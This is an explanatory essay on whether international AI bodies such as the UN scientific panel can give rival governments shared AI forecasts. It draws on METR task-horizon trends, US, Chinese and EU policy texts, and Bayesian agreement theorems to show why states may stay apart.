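# Can international bodies agree on AI forecasts when major states describe the technology in incompatible ways?

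## What a shared AI forecast is and who would have to share it

Several international bodies now try to give governments a common account of what artificial intelligence (AI) can do, how fast it is changing and what could go wrong. One is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel), a group of 40 experts. On 12 February 2026, the UN General Assembly approved the Panel's members by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. Newsday reported that China, Russia and American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour. In July the Panel published its first findings, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), and offered them to all member states as a shared evidence base. By the Panel's figures, the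 United States, which had voted against the list of members, holds 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China holds 15%.

People who discuss AI policy use the words "forecast" and "share" loosely. But whether international bodies can produce forecasts that rival governments share depends on what those words mean, and so does whether governments need to share forecasts before they can agree on anything.

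### One trend, four kinds of statement

Researchers have followed one quantity especially closely: the length of the software tasks that AI agents can complete. An agent is an AI system that plans and acts towards a goal with little supervision. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, gives each agent more than a hundred tasks and estimates how long a skilled person needs for each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the next step. For each agent METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time *t*, roughly of the form

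P(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e^(*b* ln *t* − *a*)),

where *a* and *b* come from the test results. The "50% time horizon" is the task length at which the curve crosses one half, which is *t* = e^(*a*/*b*). A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks. It does not mean that the agent can work alone for two hours, or that it can do any two-hour job outside software and neighbouring fields.

METR (2026) measured what existing systems did under stated conditions and found that the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The UN Panel, drawing on one study, gave a doubling time of four to seven months. Doubling every seven months means growth of about 3.3 times a year, and doubling every four months means 8 times, so after two years the horizon would have grown 11-fold at the slower rate and 64-fold at the faster one.

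Analysts who rework METR's time horizon data trust the growth rate of the horizons more than their level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% under every variation tried, while a plausible systematic error in the human timings could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and had estimated the rest. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, adds that increases by the same multiple are not equally difficult, since going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Governments that want a shared number would do better with the growth rate than with the level, though they would still need to interpret it carefully.

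A forecast is a statement about a future event or quantity, precise enough for someone to check later, and ideally with a probability. In the Effective Altruism Forum essay *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, the writer's median guess for the best 50% horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours. The 20th percentile was about 15 hours and the 80th about 40, which implies a 60% chance of a figure between the two. A new model soon reached an estimated 12 hours, and the guess began to look low. But METR warned in May 2026 that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so they could not reliably test most of the forecast range. In November, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

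Much of the forecasting in official documents does not meet this definition. The UN Panel wrote that agents will "soon" complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks if the trend continues, but it gave no date or probability. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gave a date, saying that agents will complete tasks of several days by 2030 if the trend holds, but did not say how likely the trend is to hold.

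A scenario describes a possible future without giving it a probability. Bengio and colleagues printed four scenarios for 2030 developed by the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. In the slowest, progress stalls and AI systems do tasks of a few hours with much human help. In a faster one, they complete many month-long professional tasks, and in the fastest they match or surpass people at cognitive work generally. The OECD judged all four plausible and did not rank them. The best-known storyline, *AI 2027*, combines scenario and forecast by including checkable numbers in a narrative. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) later scored those numbers and found progress at about 65% of the storyline's pace, a figure they raised to about 75% in July. Their group states its actual beliefs separately. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues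 (2026) made a very aggressive forecast in November, giving a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

A national narrative is a government's public account of what AI is, what is at stake, who or what is the threat, and what should be done. At the February vote, the American representative spoke of technologies "that will determine economic and strategic competition in the twenty-first century". Xinhua, China's state news agency, presented AI as a potential "international public good" in *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Someone who holds the American view will probably read a doubling of the task horizon as information about who is ahead, while someone who holds the Chinese view would more naturally read it as information about how far poorer countries are falling behind. Both governments could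 accept METR's seven-month doubling time without changing their narratives.

### The bodies

Experts write the findings of two of the relevant bodies, the UN Panel and the International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report). The General Assembly created the UN Panel by consensus in August 2025, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The Panel's members summarise research for all states once a year. The Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, originated at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. According to the UK government, 30 nations agreed there to build a shared understanding of the risks of the most advanced AI.

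Governments themselves sit in the other three. The August 2025 resolution that created the Panel also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the UN's forum for policy discussion. The Dialogue opened in Geneva in July 2026, and its next session is set for May 2027 in New York, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page. The AI summits began at Bletchley and have since gone to Seoul, Paris and Delhi. Hosts have been named through 2028, but Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Future of the AI Summit Series* that each host still sets the agenda and that the secretariat is ad hoc.

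The newest is the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed and hosts in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Russia, Brazil and Indonesia are among them. The organization is outside the UN system, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). By November it had 38 founding members, and China had become the first country to approve the agreement, EconoTimes reported in *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). The organization was not yet fully operational.

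### Experts agree, governments accept, states commit

People who hope for convergence on AI may mean any of three things. Expert convergence happens when the forecasts of informed people move closer together after they share evidence and arguments. Government acceptance happens when a state endorses an assessment or uses it as the factual basis for negotiation. A signed commitment is an obligation that a state takes on. Each of these can happen without the others.

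The UN Panel comes nearest to a case of agreement among experts alone. Its 40 members, two of them from the United States and two from China, reached what they called a broad consensus on their July text. They serve in a personal capacity, and they stated that nothing in the text represents the position of any government. (Even this is weaker than convergence on forecasts. The members agreed on a summary, and no member had to endorse every point.)

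Kanishka Narayan for the United Kingdom and Ashwini Vaishnaw for India both wrote approving forewords to the 2026 edition of the Safety Report, which Narayan called "an essential tool for policymakers". The ministers endorsed the report even though its experts had not agreed on a forecast. It records open disagreement about whether progress will plateau or speed up, and treats outcomes from stagnation to better-than-human performance by 2030 as plausible. Neither government promised to do anything about these disagreements.

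The founding of the World AI Cooperation Organization shows that states can make a commitment before they have either. The signatories agreed to build an institution that will help make AI "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's account of the text. These aims are vague enough that a state can sign up to them whether it expects the task horizon to double every four months or to stop growing next year. Agreement would be harder if it required the parties to give something up.

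### What makes two narratives incompatible

Governments sometimes differ only in emphasis. At the February vote, China asked the UN Panel to make capacity-building a core issue, and the United Kingdom asked it to publish its working procedures and protect its independence. The Panel can do both. Narratives are incompatible when accepting one means giving up part of the other. They can conflict over a checkable fact, over values, or over what each side believes about the other's intentions.

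Forecasting can settle disagreements about AI only when they are about facts. Private analysts already hold the opposing views that governments might adopt. Lifland and colleagues expect AI systems to take over AI research in 2027. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, and found the extrapolated task lengths 33 and 41 times too long. The two sides could agree on a quantity to measure, a date and a judge, then wait for the result. Waiting does settle such questions, and sometimes shows that a forecast was far off. In February Bengio and colleagues reported a survey in which experts saw a 50% chance that AI would score 75% by 2030 on the undergraduate-level problems of FrontierMath, a mathematics test. By July the UN Panel had reported a top score of 88% across the test's first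 three tiers.

The hard part is finding the right quantity to forecast. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives two reasons why METR's time-horizon trend alone was not enough to forecast when AI will replace human programmers. Nobody knows what horizon would be enough, and people disagree strongly about whether growth is faster than exponential. Each of these is a crux, a question whose answer would change a person's forecast on the larger question in dispute. Two governments that accept the trend but disagree on the cruxes will still have forecasts that are years apart.

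States also disagree about values, including who ought to make decisions about AI, and a doubling time has no bearing on that question. In February, the American representative objected to the Panel on grounds of sovereignty, calling it a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", and cited no AI capability or date. At the Shanghai launch, UN Secretary-General António Guterres argued that every nation needs a seat at the table.

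Ukraine's abstention was about intentions. Its representative supported the Panel but had "serious reservations" about the expert whom Russia had nominated, citing links to Russian state institutions. Such a suspicion can be phrased as a forecast, such as the probability that a rival will break an agreement within two years. But a government has to decide whether to trust the rival before it knows the outcome, and the rival's conduct, unlike a benchmark score, can change in response to the prediction. Real narratives contain all three kinds of conflict. The claim that AI will determine strategic competition includes a prediction about the technology, a view of what matters, and a guess about what others will do with it, and better forecasts address only the prediction.

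### The evidence dilemma

Governments must also decide when they know enough to act. Bengio and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma. Policymakers who act early may lock in measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. The UN Panel uses the same term but stresses that the evidence may come too late to use. The Dialogue session of May 2027 is ten months after the Panel's July 2026 findings. In that time, the task horizon would grow 2.7-fold at the slower rate the Panel gave and 5.7-fold at the faster one.

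One option is to state the forecast as a probability, because a government can act on a 30% risk without waiting for proof. But forecasts can go out of date within months. In August 2026 the most bullish member of Lifland's group gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to replace a company's human researchers before 2029. By November every forecaster in the group expected this in 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. An annual assessment could easily still have contained the August view in November.

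Limited access to evidence makes the dilemma worse. The largest reason for that November shift was METR's inspection of the AI company Anthropic, published as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR added that much of the redacted material could plausibly be read in several ways. An official in Beijing who wanted to adopt the resulting forecast would have to trust an American organisation's judgement of evidence that an American company had redacted.

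### What each kind of evidence can show

Official documents are the most direct evidence of whether a government would accept a shared forecast, because they show what it is willing to endorse publicly. They are a poor guide to what officials privately believe, since a delegation may overstate a danger to win money or understate it to avoid a rule. Surveys and forecasting studies are more useful for studying beliefs, because they can show whether informed people's views converge when they argue, and eventually who was right. But the participants don't answer to a government and lose nothing if a rival state gains.

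Theory can show that a result is possible, for example that reasonable parties can see the same data and still disagree, or can make a deal while expecting different futures. Whether the United States and China meet the theory's assumptions is an empirical question. Laboratory games test some of those assumptions on real people and can isolate causes, but the players are volunteers with small sums at stake, not states with their security at stake.

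The history of arms control, cyber and environmental talks shows how real governments act when they have a great deal at stake. But there are few cases, and nobody can rerun a negotiation without the scientific assessment to see whether the treaty would have been agreed anyway. The record of the AI bodies is more direct evidence, but it is still very short. The UN Panel has produced one preliminary report, and its first full report is due in 2027.

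## Official documents: how the major states describe AI

The strategies, executive orders, white papers and speeches that the major states issued in 2025 and 2026 conflict mainly over who the opponent is and who should write the rules. The major states have published very little about how fast or how far AI will advance that a rival could dispute.

The table compares seven accounts on four points. C marks a claim that someone could in principle check, V a value or priority, and I a belief about what another party intends.

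| | Pace and ceiling of AI | Main danger | Main adversary | Preferred forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Bigger than the industrial revolution; no date or ceiling (C, but too vague to score) | Losing the lead (V); easier cyberattacks and weapons-making soon (C) | China, by name (I) | Coalitions that it leads (V) |
| China | Targets for adoption up to 2030; no ceiling on capability (C) | Unequal access (V); misuse by terrorists and criminals (C); an arms race (I) | Unnamed states that build exclusive blocs (I) | The UN, and the new organization in Shanghai (V) |
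| European Union | A legal threshold based on training computation; no ceiling (C) | Large-scale harm to health, safety and rights (C, V); dependence on foreign suppliers (C) | No named state | Its own law, with a scientific baseline from the UN (V) |
| India | Large gains for development; no date or ceiling (C, but vague) | Losing those gains through excessive caution (V) | No named state | AI summits and the UN (V) |
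| Developing countries at the UN | No common estimate | Exclusion from the technology (C, V) | No named state | The UN (V) |
| United Kingdom | No date or ceiling | Accidents, and companies that disclose too little (C) | No named state | AI summits and the UN (V) |
| Russia | No date or ceiling | Loss of human control over AI (C) | No named state in its 2026 UN statement | Talks between governments, by consensus (V) |

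### Few dates and no ceiling

The main American text is the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). It promises "an industrial revolution, an information revolution, and a renaissance—all at once", but does not mention artificial general intelligence, the usual term for AI that matches people across most intellectual work. It predicts that AI will complement American workers' jobs, not replace them, but gives no year or measure, so nobody could score the prediction as written.

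In September 2026 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that AI would be "bigger than the industrial revolution", according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). He also wanted to rename it "super intelligence", and a week later he ordered federal agencies to use that name. The order applies the name to whatever American law already defines as AI, as Stanciuc explains in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (2026). That law covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set, which would include software that recommends films. Researchers normally keep the word "superintelligence" for a system far better than people at almost all intellectual work, so a foreign official might mistake the new name for a forecast. Trump's stated reason for it was that "artificial" made the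 technology sound fake, and the only consultation cited in the order is a poll of his social media followers. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days to draft a proper definition for Congress.

China's government writes more about the use of AI than about its capability. In August 2025, the State Council, China's cabinet, issued *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*, usually called AI Plus, which called for AI in nearly every industry and part of society between 2025 and 2035. It set targets for the uptake of AI devices and agents to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Observers can later check whether China met these targets, but they are goals rather than forecasts, and China could meet them with models not much better than those of 2025. President Xi Jinping also emphasized use in November 2026, when he told business leaders that AI innovations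 had "reached millions of households", as Stan (2026) reported in *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 attaches extra duties to general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", meaning that their most advanced capabilities could cause large-scale harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it. This threshold identifies models that deserve attention but does not indicate how soon more capable ones will arrive.

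Officials rarely give dates, and those who do can draw criticism. In May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said that the EU now expected AI to approach human reasoning in 2026, not around 2050 as it once had. Scientists complained in an open letter that the Commission had relied on claims by the heads of American AI companies. Von der Leyen had also not defined "approach human reasoning", so the two sides had no agreed way to check the forecast when 2026 came.

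The official texts contain so few forecasts that the UN Panel could publish a doubling time for AI capabilities without contradicting any of these texts. The governments may still disagree about how fast AI will advance, because the US and Chinese governments could have published the same documents while privately holding very different expectations.

### Similar fears in a different order

The accounts overlap most on misuse by non-state actors. The White House plan warns that the most powerful systems may bring new national security risks "in the near future", including cyberattacks and help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It proposes that suppliers of synthetic DNA screen their customers and that the United States work with allies to spread the practice. At a Security Council meeting in September 2026, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, urged states to fight the misuse of AI by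 terrorists, extremists and international criminal gangs, according to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026). The EU's AI Act also lists lower barriers to chemical and biological weapons among the systemic risks.

A forecast about this hazard would fit into all three narratives. Experts might, for example, estimate the probability that a person without laboratory training uses AI to make a known pathogen before 2029. No government would have to change its view of its rivals to accept the number. (It might still object to publication, since a detailed estimate could help an attacker.)

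Governments also agree, at least in words, that people should stay in control of AI. Fu asked that humans always make the final decision in military uses, and Xi called for human control of AI when he met Trump in Shenzhen in November, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). At the Security Council meeting, Russia's deputy representative called human control the first requirement for reducing the risks. He also wanted each state to decide on its own controls, according to Xinhua's *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026).

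But "human control" doesn't specify which humans are in control or what they control. In EU law, it means that a person oversees each high-risk system and can stop it. The American plan uses it in a technical sense. It acknowledges that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, and proposes research to make models easier to understand and control. American officials have also used it in a political sense, seeking more control for the government and less for developers. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 told agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. The United States, Russia, China and the EU could all sign a statement in favour of human control and then follow conflicting policies.

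In *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (2019), Jobin, Ienca and Vayena found the same pattern in 84 earlier sets of guidelines from governments, companies and other organisations. Five principles, including transparency and fairness, each appeared in more than half of the documents, but the writers disagreed about what the principles meant, why they mattered and how to apply them. The study did not cover national strategies, but it gives reason not to assume that documents using the same words take the same positions.

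The governments also rank the dangers differently. American texts treat losing the AI race as the worst outcome. The 2025 plan argues that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain the economic and military benefits. Fu said that AI must not become a game for rich countries and rich people, and much of the developing world shares his priority. The organisers of the UN's Global Dialogue received more than 1,500 written submissions before it opened in Geneva in July 2026. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help with skills, computing and institutions) first, while most other groups put safety first.

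India's government shares the concern about access and also dislikes heavy regulation. In its AI governance guidelines of November 2025, it ranked responsible innovation above cautionary restraint, a preference that an American official could share. Brazil broadly shares the concern about access, but President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva called for regulation of AI and large technology companies in his September 2026 speech at the UN. Developing countries therefore share a complaint about access more than a view of risk. A forecast of who will have computing power in 2030 would probably interest them more than a forecast of when AI will automate research.

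### Naming the opponent

American officials name China. In the 2025 plan the White House gave a section the title "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies" and accused Chinese companies of trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. It also told a government testing centre to examine Chinese models for Communist Party talking points. Trump's version at the UN was shorter. Stan (2026), in *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*, reports that he said "whoever wins super intelligence wins" and claimed a large lead over China. (Vladimir Putin had made a similar remark in 2017, when he told students that the leader in AI would rule the world.)

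Chinese officials tend to describe their opponent by its conduct rather than by name. Fu criticised states that form exclusive "small circles" in technology and force others to choose sides, and his audience would have understood that he meant the United States. He argued that such blocs slow technical progress, hurt smaller countries and split the world into systems that cannot work together. Chinese officials have described AI as an international public good since at least the 2025 plan, which Xinhua's *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reproduces.

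The two countries' descriptions of AI conflict directly over computer chips. Fu claimed that every country has a right to choose its AI technology, products and services according to its own needs and the market. America's AI Action Plan says that denying advanced computing power to foreign adversaries is a matter of national security, and asks allies to adopt the same export controls. A government cannot fully accept both positions, because the controls restrict the choice that Fu claims as a right, and they do so whatever the trend in AI capabilities.

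A shared forecast might even make this dispute worse. If both governments expected AI to soon give its owner a decisive military advantage, American officials who distrust China would have more reason to withhold chips, and Chinese officials who distrust the United States would have more reason to fear the controls. If both instead expected progress to stall, the chips would matter less and a compromise might be easier. The effect of a shared forecast therefore depends on what each government believes about the other's intentions.

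Most other governments name no adversary. The EU is concerned about dependence. When its officials speak of technological sovereignty, they mean that Europe should be able to build and run critical technology without relying on suppliers that a foreign government could cut off. Analysts can measure how much of Europe's computing, cloud services and models comes from abroad, but how much dependence is tolerable is a political judgement. This concern also puts the EU in an unusual position, because it depends heavily on American companies and is a partner of the American government.

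### Who should write the rules

Trump told the General Assembly that his government would have no part in a "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (2026). His administration wants international arrangements, but with partners it chooses. In its 2025 plan, it preferred controls agreed among smaller groups of countries to relying solely on treaty bodies open to everyone. In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a non-binding partnership to secure supplies of semiconductors, AI and rare earths. Tanner and colleagues counted 24 signatories to the partnership after a summit in June 2026, where the United States and 34 other nations also signed a statement in favour of AI growth.

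China's government wants the UN to be the main channel for global governance and wants developing countries to have more say. It set out this position in June 2026 in a white paper on global governance generally, the State Council Information Office's *More Just and Equitable Global Governance* (2026). The white paper links AI governance to trade, stable supply chains and access to technology for developing countries, according to MLex's *China white paper stresses AI cooperation, trade in global governance* (2026). At the launch, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, invited countries to join the World AI Cooperation Organization (Zhao, *China welcomes wider participation in global AI cooperation body*, 2026). A month later, at a conference in Shanghai, Chinese ministries guided the release of a plan on AI ethics. The plan works within the UN's 2024 Pact for the Future and asks countries to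 sort AI risks into categories and tiers, according to Xinhua's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026).

The EU's representative in Geneva, Roberto Viola, asked for a credible and independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. In the major powers' statements, he came closest to explicitly demanding what the UN Panel is supposed to provide. France's foreign minister, who chaired the September Security Council meeting, urged states to write common rules within the UN. The British foreign secretary told the same meeting that people would get the great benefits of AI only once regulation was in place.

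Russia appears to side with China, since it voted for the members of the UN Panel and signed the Shanghai agreement. But its deputy representative wanted states to set controls nationally and wanted all dialogue to be intergovernmental and by consensus. This is close to the American view on whether an international body should be able to bind a state. A consensus rule would also let any state, including Russia, block a text.

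Governments are less committed to a single forum than their speeches suggest. Germany, the Netherlands and the EU joined Pax Silica in late June 2026, and less than two weeks later the EU was asking the UN for a scientific baseline. Most governments look to the American coalition to secure supplies and to the UN for knowledge and legitimacy. Washington and Beijing face a starker choice because each sees the other's preferred forum partly as a tool of influence.

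### How the language has changed since 2023

In November 2023 the United States, China, the EU, India and the United Kingdom signed the same declaration at Bletchley Park. They agreed that the most capable AI models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional. The major states' descriptions of AI would have looked more compatible then, at least on its dangers.

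The American description of AI has changed the most. *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which President Joe Biden signed two days before the Bletchley summit, described AI as having extraordinary potential for "both promise and peril". It listed fraud, bias, disinformation, lost jobs and threats to national security among the possible harms. Trump revoked it on taking office in January 2025. Days later he signed an order making it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025). In its July 2025 plan, his administration asked the government's standards agency to delete references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its framework for managing AI risk. In November 2025 Trump launched a programme to apply AI to science, and described the United States as "in a race for global technology dominance" (Ballotpedia, *Launching the Genesis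 Mission*, 2025).

Security returned in narrower form in the White House's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. In it, Trump acknowledged that advanced AI brings "new national security considerations" and invited developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to certain models before release. Giving access is voluntary, and he expressly ruled out compulsory licences. By September he was telling the UN that he would not "stifle growth".

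In under fifteen months, the United States went from describing AI in terms of "promise and peril" to "dominance". The obvious cause is the change of president. AI capabilities rose throughout that period, so the evidence alone would hardly have made a government less worried about the broad set of harms on Biden's list. A scientific panel that the United States accepted in 2023 could therefore have lost that acceptance in 2025 even if its work contained no errors.

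China has described AI's dangers more consistently. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 called for human control of AI, opposed exclusive groups, and warned of misuse by terrorists, extremists and organised criminals. Fu repeated all of this almost three years later. But China's proposals have changed. In 2023 it put forward principles and supported work under the UN. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed an organisation, and by July 2026 other states were signing its founding agreement. At home, China added AI Plus, a decade-long drive for adoption.

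European officials still use the concept of systemic risk but now worry more about falling behind. Von der Leyen told the Paris summit in February 2025 that the AI race was far from over and that global leadership was "still up for grabs". In 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems by 16 months, though the Act's transparency rules took effect on schedule in August. The United Kingdom, which had made catastrophic risk the theme of the Bletchley summit, renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and gave more weight to crime and national security. India, which had signed the Bletchley declaration, hosted its own summit in February 2026 and centred it on development.

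The governments have borrowed from one another, so talk of a race is no longer confined to Washington, or concern about security to London. This makes their vocabularies more alike but does not bring their aims closer, because governments that describe AI as a race usually each intend to win it.

### Officials who contradict their own side

Getting a government to accept a forecast requires knowing what the government thinks, and its officials do not always agree. At the UN, Trump mocked people who say that "AI is going to kill us all" and compared them to those who warned of disaster from global warming. In a plan written fourteen months earlier, his own advisers had said that the inner workings of the most advanced systems are poorly understood, which makes the systems hard to predict and hard to use in defence or wherever lives are at stake. A person can consistently reject predictions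 of extinction and accept that AI is unpredictable. But a diplomat in Beijing or Brussels who read only the speech would think the United States much less concerned about AI than one who read only the plan.

In one statement, Fu backed the UN as the main channel for AI governance and invited states to join the World AI Cooperation Organization, which is outside the UN system. Chinese officials see the two as complementary, but a sceptical government could reasonably ask whose advice would prevail if the two bodies disagreed. In the EU, Viola's demand for an independent scientific baseline is in tension with von der Leyen's prediction about human reasoning, because the dispute over her prediction was about the kind of evidence he wanted.

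These differences suggest that speeches are weak evidence that a government accepts an assessment. Better evidence would be the government using the assessment in a document that directs its agencies, as the 2025 plan directs the American civil service. Even that use could be short-lived, as the revocation of Biden's order shows.

### What close reading can and cannot show

In *Talking AI into Being* (2022), Bareis and Katzenbach closely read AI policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany to compare the stories that each government told about the future. The stories had strikingly similar structures. Each government presented AI as inevitable and hugely disruptive, invoked international competition, and then offered national leadership as the answer. But the futures they described differed widely, in line with their politics, economies and cultures.

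The newer texts fit this description well. Both the American plan and China's 2025 plan treat AI as the source of an industrial transformation, and neither seriously considers that it might fall short of expectations. If the pattern holds generally, governments already assume that AI will matter enormously, and they share this assumption because it justifies action and spending. The study is of limited use here because it covers only four countries and predates the chatbots that made AI a subject for heads of government. Its method also depends on interpretation, so other readers might have grouped the same passages differently.

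Governments wrote all of these texts to persuade someone. American officials wrote the 2025 plan partly for investors and companies, and Fu was speaking to developing countries whose support China wants. The records of who said what also need care. When Stan wrote about Trump's UN speech, she could find no official transcript, and news organisations' versions differed in places. The report of the Security Council meeting comes from Xinhua, China's state news agency, which summarised the remarks of the American speaker, Kratsios, in one sentence saying that rapid progress is no reason to press pause.

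Classified assessments may differ from the published documents. The June 2026 order set up a secret process for deciding which American models are powerful enough to need special treatment, and under the 2025 plan, intelligence agencies are to collect information on foreign AI projects. American officials have therefore probably made more specific judgements about capability, and about China's position, than they have published. If they disagree with Chinese officials about how fast AI is advancing, the disagreement is probably in documents that neither government will show the other.

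## Theory: why the same evidence can leave states apart

American and Chinese officials may privately expect very different things from AI. A body such as the UN Panel gives both the same evidence, which would seem likely to bring their forecasts closer together. Economists and philosophers have worked out when this happens among rational parties, meaning those that use a formula called Bayes' rule to revise probabilities in light of evidence. A party's prior is the probability it gives a claim before seeing the evidence, and its posterior is the probability it gives afterwards.

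### When rational parties have to agree

Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that two people with the same prior must assign the same probability to an event if their posteriors for it are common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other's posterior, each knows that the other knows, and so on. This holds even if they have seen different evidence, provided that each has updated on it correctly. Aumann notes that posteriors are common knowledge among people who tell each other their estimates and trust each other.

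The proof is short. If the first person's estimate *q*₁ is common knowledge, there is a set of possible situations that both people know includes the actual one, and the first person would estimate *q*₁ in every one of them. The first person's probability for the event given only that set must then be *q*₁. By the same reasoning, the second person's probability given that set must be their own estimate, *q*₂. Both people have the same prior, so *q*₁ = *q*₂.

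Aumann illustrates the theorem with a coin of unknown bias. Two people at first treat every bias as equally likely. One privately sees a toss land heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3. The other privately sees a different toss land tails and puts the chance at 1/3. When they exchange these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2.

Knowing each other's estimates is not enough to make two people agree. In an adaptation of another of Aumann's examples, a new AI model is in one of four equally likely conditions and is dangerous in conditions 1 and 4. An American analyst can tell only whether it is in the first two conditions or the last two. A Chinese analyst can tell only whether it is in condition 4. If the true condition is 1, the American puts the probability of danger at 1/2 and the Chinese analyst puts it at 1/3, even though each can work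 out the other's estimate.

The two analysts agree once they exchange estimates. When the Chinese analyst announces 1/3, everyone can rule out condition 4. The American then repeats 1/2. This unchanged estimate still gives the Chinese analyst new information, because in condition 3 the American would by now have dropped to zero. The Chinese analyst can therefore rule out condition 3 too and moves to 1/2.

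Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) proved in *We Can't Disagree Forever* that two people with the same prior will eventually agree if they take turns announcing their estimates, provided each could have received only finitely many different pieces of information. This may take many rounds in which neither estimate changes. The agreed estimate may also differ from the one they would reach by pooling everything they know. If two people each see a different one of two fair coin flips and estimate the probability that the coins match, both say 50% and agree at once, although together they know the answer. An international body that collected only probabilities from governments could likewise miss what the governments collectively know.

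### How the assumptions fail between governments

The assumption of a common prior is disputed. Aumann cites the economist John Harsanyi, who argued that rational people can differ only because they have different information. If so, most of the gap between Washington and Beijing should close once they share what they know. Aumann was less sure, since people who respect each other's judgement often disagree about probabilities. He wrote that reconciling probabilities makes sense as an exchange of information, but not where the priors are innately different. Governments have no long record of cases similar to AI in 2030 from which to form a common prior, so they must rely on analogies and on their views of technology and of each other.

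Common knowledge fails because governments keep secrets. In a variation on the coin example, each person sees four tosses, but neither knows how many the other saw. One sees three heads and a tail, the other three tails and a head. They report 2/3 and 1/3, exactly as they would after one toss each. Since neither knows how much evidence supports the other's number, each may give more weight to their own. A foreign intelligence agency faces the same problem when its counterpart shares an estimate but not its sources. In Aumann's model, further rounds of exchange would still produce agreement because both people start with the same expectations about how many tosses the other might have seen, but rival agencies have no such shared expectations about each other's sources.

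Governments may not update correctly either. Aumann reports a suggestion by the psychologist Amos Tversky that people may disregard information that is unpleasant or does not fit what they already think. But governments can still disagree widely even if they make no such errors.

### The same evidence, different priors

Suppose one government puts the probability of a dangerous AI capability by 2030 at 5% and another puts it at 40%. Both then see a test result that is four times as likely if the capability will arrive by then as if it will not. Under Bayes' rule, each government should multiply its earlier odds by four. The sceptical government's odds go from 1:19 to 4:19, a probability of about 17%. The worried government's go from 2:3 to 8:3, about 73%. Both have updated correctly, but the gap between them has grown from 35 percentage points to about 55.

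More results of the same strength, each independent of the others, would eventually close the gap:

| Results seen | Sceptical government | Worried government | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 40% | 35 |
| 1 | 17% | 73% | 55 |
| 2 | 46% | 91% | 46 |
| 3 | 77% | 98% | 21 |
| 4 | 93% | 99% | 6 |

The worried government's odds remain about 12.7 times the sceptical government's throughout. The percentages converge only because both approach 100%.

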